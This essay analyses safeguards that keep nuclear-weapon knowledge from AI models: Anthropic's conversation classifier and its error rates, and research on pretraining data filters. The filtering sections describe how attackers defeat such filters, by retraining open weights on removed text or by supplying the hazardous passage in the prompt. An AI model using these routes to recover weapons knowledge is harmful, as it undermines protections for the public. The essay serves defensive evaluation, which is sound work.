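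| | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 208 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 81 |

The classifier's score of 96.2 percent is a good result, since flagging every prompt would have scored 73 percent. But the evidence for a low false-alarm rate comes from only about 81 benign prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of all harmless conversations would still have had a 44 percent chance of flagging none of these 81. The test can rule out only false-alarm rates above about 3.6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

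That matters because hardly any real nuclear conversations are attempts to build a weapon. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the true share. Suppose it is 100 in a million, and the classifier catches 95 of the 100:

| False alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 3.6% | 36,000 | 1 in 380 |

All three rates are consistent with the published test. Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm to show that the true rate was below 0.1 percent.

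Even this assumes that the test prompts resembled real conversations, and Anthropic found that they only partly did. Its synthetic prompts were clearly harmful or clearly benign, while actual traffic was "more complex and surprising". When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. The mistake is understandable, since questions about how close a country is to a bomb share much of their vocabulary with questions about how to build one.

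Anthropic caught these errors with a second tool that summarizes several flagged conversations together. A question about enrichment may look suspicious on its own but not when grouped with others that mention the same news story. The company concluded that combining tools works better than relying on one. It hasn't published how many conversations the classifier flagged or how many of the flags were wrong, so the table can't be filled in with real numbers.

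The detection rate also needs careful reading. Anthropic hasn't reported whether it tested the final classifier on new prompts or on ones it had already used to refine it, which would inflate the detection rate. The classifier also ran on only part of the traffic. If that part was a tenth, it would have caught about 9.5 percent of all harmful conversations. As evidence that the classifier worked in practice, Anthropic reported that it had flagged prompts from the company's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running. That was a fair surprise test, but professionals had written those prompts to be alarming, and a spy would presumably try to sound like a student.

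### What system cards report about nuclear risk

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and how they tested it for dangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released that September, has a long section on chemical and biological weapons, but its table of contents lists no nuclear tests.

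The card reports the biological results in detail. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. The card also includes experts' ratings of how much the model helped them plan an attack, and the errors they found. Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data, so Anthropic can write its own questions, hire outside experts to grade the answers and publish the scores.

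A test like this for nuclear risk would need an answer key, and the most important answers are classified. Publishing a score could also be a problem, because readers who could put the same questions to the same model would know from a high NNSA score that most of its answers were right. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to publish less about nuclear risk than about biological risk, but it also means that the public has to trust the companies and the government.

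### Is there anything for the classifier to protect?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the project is both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it cannot reveal any and the classifier serves no purpose.

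When Anthropic announced the classifier, it argued that nuclear physics serves both reactors and weapons, and that as models become more capable, developers need to watch whether those models can give users dangerous technical knowledge. It also said that a private company would find this hard to judge alone. This case for the classifier is partly about future models, so it doesn't depend on Claude having known a secret in 2025.

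Khlaaf is right that the published evidence doesn't establish a danger. Anthropic showed that the classifier can recognize worrying questions, but it didn't show that Claude would have given useful answers to them. Only NNSA's unpublished findings could show whether it would have.

But her premise is weaker. The Livermore physicists had no access to nuclear secrets either, and experienced weapon designers took the physicists' design seriously. Models have also become better at working things out. According to Anthropic's September card, its newest model has improved "novel mathematical and scientific reasoning", although the experts who tested it on biology found it rarely produced new ideas.

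Those experts also reported confident answers that were off by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught such mistakes more often than those who didn't. If the same is true of nuclear questions, a newcomer with a chatbot still has no way to know whether the answer is right, just as the Livermore physicists had none. That lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, since a knowledgeable user could catch many of the errors.

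The classifier may also be useful even if Claude knows no secrets, because someone who repeatedly asks how to build a nuclear weapon is worth noticing whatever answers they get. On that view, it mainly protects against people who might seek a weapon, and calling it a guard on nuclear secrets overstates how much it protects information.

### AI on systems cleared for Restricted Data

The weapons complex has been adopting AI for its own work. By early 2026, Claude was available across the Livermore laboratory, which has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Much of a national laboratory's work is unclassified, so this doesn't mean Claude could read weapon files.

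On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported a week later that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its use of the company's products.

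The dispute exposed a risk in building a nuclear classifier through a voluntary partnership, though it was unrelated to the classifier itself. Without NNSA, Anthropic could keep running the classifier, but it could not write new indicators with the same confidence or have anyone with access to the secrets check the results on later models.

In June 2026, NNSA announced the first cloud system authorized for Secret/Restricted Data across the whole weapons enterprise. It connects distant laboratories and factories. NNSA plans to use it for engineering, simulation and data analysis, and for its first projects under the Genesis Mission, a national program that President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. NNSA did not name any AI models in the announcement.

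The legal question about weights would be much simpler on such a system. If NNSA trained a model on weapon documents, hardly anyone would dispute that the weights incorporated Restricted Data, and the government would own them and control every copy. Even if a cleared engineer asked the model for a summary that contained nothing secret, someone would still have to review the output before it left the system, because the model could have drawn on any document in its training data.

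## Filtering training data: what carries over from nuclear classification and what does not

Most developers have no weapon documents to train on. They train their models on public text, mainly web crawls (large collections of copied web pages), and choose what to leave out.

### From word lists to trained classifiers

The simplest pretraining filter is a blocklist. A program searches each document for listed words and discards those that contain too many. This is fast enough to run on a whole web crawl, but word matching can't separate a history of enrichment from instructions for enriching uranium.

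A trained classifier takes more of the context into account. Its developer collects examples of wanted and unwanted documents and trains a small language model on them to score new ones. Lowering the threshold for removal improves recall, the share of hazardous documents the filter catches, but usually reduces precision, the share of removed documents that are hazardous. A large language model can work from a written description of what to remove, but running one over a whole crawl takes too much compute. A developer may therefore use a filter that needs little compute to flag suspicious documents, then a better one to examine only those.

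### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test of such a filter, an attempt to build models that never learn the biology most relevant to biological weapons. Experts picked out 24,453 scientific papers as close to dangerous knowledge. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of them, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The filter flagged any document containing two or more of these terms. In the two-stage version, a classifier trained on about 198,000 labeled examples then determined which flagged documents were removed.

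In tests on labeled documents, the blocklist caught 98 percent of the target papers, but between 42 and 56 percent of what it flagged was harmless. On real web text, it flagged 8.42 percent of the 410 million documents in the main training collection, or about 34.5 million. A two-stage version with a high classifier threshold removed 0.94 percent, or about 3.9 million. If that classifier was roughly right, about eight of every nine documents the blocklist flagged were harmless, a higher share than in the labeled tests.

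The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with more science in it. The "strong" filter used the blocklist alone throughout. The "weak" filter added the classifier in the last phase, where it removed 4.96 percent of documents, compared with 9.36 percent for the strong filter.

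| Test (percent correct) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard questions, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazard questions, each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing on the hazard questions when they couldn't compare the four answers, and their general scores hardly changed. They did better on multiple choice, perhaps because the answers' wording gives hints. On the original question set, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, and the researchers discarded 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question. The unfiltered model also had fairly little knowledge of the subject, so the experiment shows that a filter can stop a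 weak model from learning a modest amount.

Filtering helped most against retraining. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further on the text its developer left out, which usually undoes other safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the target papers, more than ten times as much training as models with only post-pretraining safeguards could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't much in absolute terms, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can easily run a few thousand more. They expect collecting high-quality dangerous text to be harder. That may be especially true of nuclear weapons, since an attacker would need something like the bibliography that reviewers withheld from the Nth Country report.

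The filter failed when the information was in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when each question came with the passage that contained its answer. A user who already has a document, or a model that can search the web, can therefore get around the filter. Further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text blocked these answers, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who retrained the model and supplied the passage. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, but this often raised their hazard scores.

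### What the companies disclose

In a similar experiment with a wider target, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried to remove harmful text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They compared six kinds of classifier, ranging from one that matched the names of dangerous things to Claude 3.5 Sonnet applying a written policy. Claude was the most accurate on test documents but too expensive to run on the full dataset, so they used a much smaller model trained on labeled examples.

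This filter reduced accuracy on hazard questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Chen and colleagues call this a 33 percent reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25 percent that guessing would earn:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

They found no significant loss on harmless subjects. But when they added Claude as a second stage, the filter stopped working and hazard scores rose slightly. They attribute this to the test documents, which a language model had written and which differed from real web pages. A nuclear filter could have the same problem, because its builders would probably also have to rely on invented examples, as Anthropic did for its nuclear conversation classifier.

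Other disclosures are much shorter. OpenAI reports that it filtered the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025, with weapons filters it had built for GPT-4o, which were aimed especially at hazardous biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on the same models, adds that the company cut several biology datasets by about half. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card mentions, in general terms, filters for personal information and for harmful or sensitive content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content and leaves filters for individual harms for future work.

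O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that no leading developer had explained precisely what it filtered, how it did so, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. A company has some reason to be vague about a nuclear filter, since a detailed blocklist would show readers which information matters, but that doesn't explain why it can't publish the share of text it removed.

### Why nobody has published a nuclear result

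No public study seems to have measured how filtering affects a model's nuclear knowledge. Anthropic's filter covered nuclear text, but Chen and colleagues took their hazard questions from a benchmark with no nuclear section. The harmful documents they used to compare classifiers came from the same benchmark.

That benchmark is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to develop (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). *The WMDP Benchmark* sorts knowledge into green for general science, red for dangerous knowledge, and yellow for knowledge that is closely related to red or a component of it. The public questions are all yellow. Experts withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and lawyers checked the rest against export controls. Two models scored about the same on the 122 private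 questions as on the public ones, which suggests that yellow questions are a fair substitute for red ones.

The paper lists nuclear weapons among the dangers that prompted the work, but neither it nor the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, explains why the questions leave them out. The secrecy rules are a likely reason. Writing good yellow questions requires knowing where the red begins. The people who know this best for nuclear weapons have clearances, and the no-comment rule would stop them from approving an answer key. Experts without clearances could write questions from open sources, but on the born-secret reading a correct question about weapon design might itself be Restricted Data. It may also simply be that the project's experts worked in other fields.

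NNSA could fill part of this gap by testing a filtered and an unfiltered model on secret questions, inside a classified system, and publishing only the relative drop in score. Readers would learn whether the filter worked without learning how many answers either model got right.

### Newer methods

Work since late 2025 suggests that removing whole documents is crude. Models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from short quotations in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual words and phrases and kept the rest of each document. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction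 was about 1/30. Models trained on word-filtered data also learned to refuse medical questions without refusing ordinary ones, whereas a model trained on document-filtered data confused the two.

How long such ignorance lasts depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the fifth of their training text that a classifier ranked as most medical. An attacker then needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a short novel, to train a model with about a billion weights to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. In another test, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens.

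Even the higher figure is far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which is probably easier to recover than the ability to answer hard questions correctly. Their unfiltered model was also small and briefly trained, so the attacker had a smaller gap to close. Neither number shows how much training a large filtered model would need to recover knowledge of nuclear engineering.

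Two other methods don't rely entirely on deletion. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training that concentrates unwanted knowledge in particular weights, which the developer later erases. In tests it handled mislabeled documents better than filtering did, which would help with nuclear text, where many labels would be wrong. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes rewriting unsafe web text in a safer context. This could preserve the history in a document about weapons, though a careless rewrite might add errors.

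According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviors. The filtering experiments mostly removed broad domains, such as all of medicine. A nuclear filter would have a harder task because it would have to remove a few narrow subjects and keep everything around them.

### A sample rule

The presumptions in the Code of Federal Regulations are a good starting point because they come in pairs, so a reviewer sees what to keep beside what to withhold. A nuclear filter modeled on them could use this table:

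| Subject | Keep | Remove |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and materials | Basic science and the properties of materials under ordinary conditions | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if mainly weapon designers need them |
| Making nuclear material | What a process does and why it works | Working details of critical steps or components |
| Reactors | Civilian power reactors and their fuel, apart from enrichment technology | Features that only military reactors need |
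| Weapons | History, policy, effects, and the existence of safety features | Detailed designs and specifications, and ways to defeat safety features |

It would also need a few instructions for applying the table:

1. Judge each passage separately, and cut only the passages that fail.
2. Don't keep a passage merely because it is public, but do keep facts that ordinary textbooks state.
3. Remove a collection of permitted facts if its selection and arrangement amount to instructions.
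4. Keep a passage if there is significant doubt about the need to remove it.
5. Never remove a passage to spare anyone embarrassment, or if it concerns only health or the environment.

The second instruction departs from the regulations, under which wide publication is a reason not to classify new information. Everything in a crawl is already public, so that test would exempt all of it. Textbook facts are a practical exception because they appear in so many documents that no filter could remove them all.

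Here is how a blocklist and the rule would treat five invented documents:

| Document | Blocklist | Sample rule |
|---|---|---|
| Physics textbook | Probably removes it | Keep: basic science |
| Encyclopedia article on enrichment | Removes it | Keep: a general description of a process |
| News report on a country's enrichment plant | Removes it | Keep: policy, with no working details |
| Engineer's memoir with two disputed passages | Removes all of it | Cut one passage and keep the rest |
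| Detailed specification of a critical component | May miss it | Remove |

The blocklist does badly on the specification because such a document may consist mostly of part numbers and measurements, with no mention of what the part is for. A classifier trained on good examples could recognize such a specification.

The memoir is the hard case. Suppose the first disputed passage explains in working detail how the engineer's crew made a critical component. The rule removes that passage. The second is a passing remark about a delivery. A former colleague insists it is sensitive, but the rule keeps it because nothing in it appears to be a working detail. A DOE official could check a classification guide and might find that the remark reveals more than the first passage, but the developer has no such guide.

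### A thousand documents in a billion

Even an accurate filter removes mostly harmless text, because hazardous documents are so rare. Suppose a crawl holds a billion documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous, and a filter catches 95 percent of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

- hazardous documents removed: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- harmless documents removed: 0.01 × 999,999,000 ≈ 10 million

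About one in 10,500 of the documents the filter removes is hazardous, and 50 hazardous documents stay in the crawl. For half of the removed documents to be hazardous, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless document in a million.

A second classifier helps a lot if it is as accurate as the first and makes different mistakes. But both are likely to wrongly flag some of the same harmless documents, such as reactor manuals. The last row of this table shows the result if the second classifier wrongly confirms 20 percent of the harmless documents it receives.

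| Filter | Hazardous removed | Hazardous left | Harmless removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 950 | 50 | 10 million |
| Two stages, unrelated mistakes | About 900 | About 100 | 100,000 |
| Two stages, shared mistakes | About 900 | About 100 | 2 million |

The second stage also makes human review possible. At one document per minute, the pace at Los Alamos in 1973, a person could check 100,900 documents in a working year. Checking ten million would take more than 80 years. But reviewers would also make mistakes, and the second stage already doubles the number of hazardous documents left in the crawl. If a hazardous fact appears in five documents, the chance of removing all five falls from 77 percent with one stage to 60 percent with two.

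Losing ten million documents, 1 percent of the crawl, would affect some subjects much more than others. If the crawl had 20 million documents on nuclear subjects and most of the false alarms were among them, the model would lose nearly half of what it could have learned about reactors, radiation medicine and the Cold War. *Deep Ignorance* removed a much larger share of its data without much effect on general tests, but a general test with a handful of nuclear questions might not detect a loss like this.

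The developer couldn't easily measure recall either. With random sampling, it would have to read a million pages, on average, to find each hazardous document. *Deep Ignorance* avoided this problem because experts had already assembled its target papers. Government experts are the people best qualified to assemble a similar collection for nuclear weapons.

### Labels that experts can't give

A developer can't get around this by hiring a retired weapon designer to label web pages. The no-comment rule covers classification status as well as accuracy, so the designer would break it by marking a page as secret.

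NNSA could filter a crawl itself and return the rest, but this might be worse than no filter because the original crawl is public. Anyone could compare the two versions and get a list of the pages that the government considers dangerous. That compilation would be more useful than most of the pages on it. O'Brien and colleagues had a milder form of this worry and didn't release the text their filters had removed. The ten million false alarms would help here, since the 950 hazardous documents would be hard to find among them. The Central Intelligence Agency withdrew harmless records from the archives for the same reason. It is therefore hard to make a filter precise without revealing which pages are hazardous.

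Still, filtering doesn't require knowing which pages are right. The sample rule depends on a passage's subject and level of detail, which a nuclear engineer without a clearance can judge. The filter will remove wrong designs along with correct ones, but nobody needs the wrong ones. The official presumptions are the part of nuclear classification that carries over best, because they let people sort most material without knowing the secrets and use a guide only for the doubtful remainder.

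Correcting a mistake is harder for a developer than for DOE. If the department decides that a topic no longer needs protection, reviewers can start releasing documents under the new guidance. A developer who improves a filter has to train a new model to get the full benefit, and can't recall the old one if its weights are already public.

### What a filter can't withhold

Classification is meant to keep information from everyone without authorization. A pretraining filter keeps information from one model but leaves it on the web, where people and other models can still read it. This makes the filter easier to justify in one respect, because it doesn't stop anyone from publishing and needs no injunction. It also makes the filter much weaker, as the results on questions with supplied passages showed.

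O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can search for a document don't need the model to find it for them. That is a fair reply for a simple question with a published answer, but it is less convincing for a pile of contradictory reports on a technical subject, where a capable model could help the reader work out which to believe. The researchers also see a use for this weakness, since a company that keeps control of its model could give approved users a database of the missing material, much as the AEC gave access permits to companies in the 1950s.

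Removing documents also doesn't remove a model's ability to reason, so it might still work out a hazardous explanation from passages that the rule rightly keeps. The third instruction in the sample rule catches compilations written by people, but not those a model makes itself. Filtering out facts is therefore likely to achieve less as models get better at science. The published experiments provide little evidence about this danger because their models were too small to do much original work.

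### Is a nuclear filter worth having?

The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor users or withdraw a flawed model after release, and users can easily remove other safeguards. Even the most computationally demanding filter in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training. Filtering also seems suited to weapon specifications, which are precise and found in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for knowledge of this kind and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

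The main argument against filtering is that the benefit may be very small. The main obstacle for a country or group seeking a bomb is getting nuclear material, and leaving a few hundred pages out of a model's training data doesn't change that. The harm is easier to foresee, since a careless filter would make the model worse at reactor safety, arms control and history.

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a different objection, that a tool for removing dangerous knowledge can also remove historical events or political views. Someone who tampers with a public dataset could also influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. This worry is reasonable, since the AEC used secrecy to hide radiation experiments. A ban on removing embarrassing text, like the fifth instruction, does little unless outsiders can check that developers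 follow it. Developers could make this possible by publishing the rule and the share of text removed in each subject, and by letting an independent reviewer see a sample.

A narrow filter on detailed specifications and the working details of material production is probably worth its small drawbacks for a model whose weights will be public. It matters less for a model that stays on the company's servers, because the company can also watch for suspicious questions. A filter that removes everything with nuclear vocabulary is hard to justify for either. Until someone measures how filtering affects a model's nuclear knowledge, a developer has little basis for saying that filtering has made its model safe.
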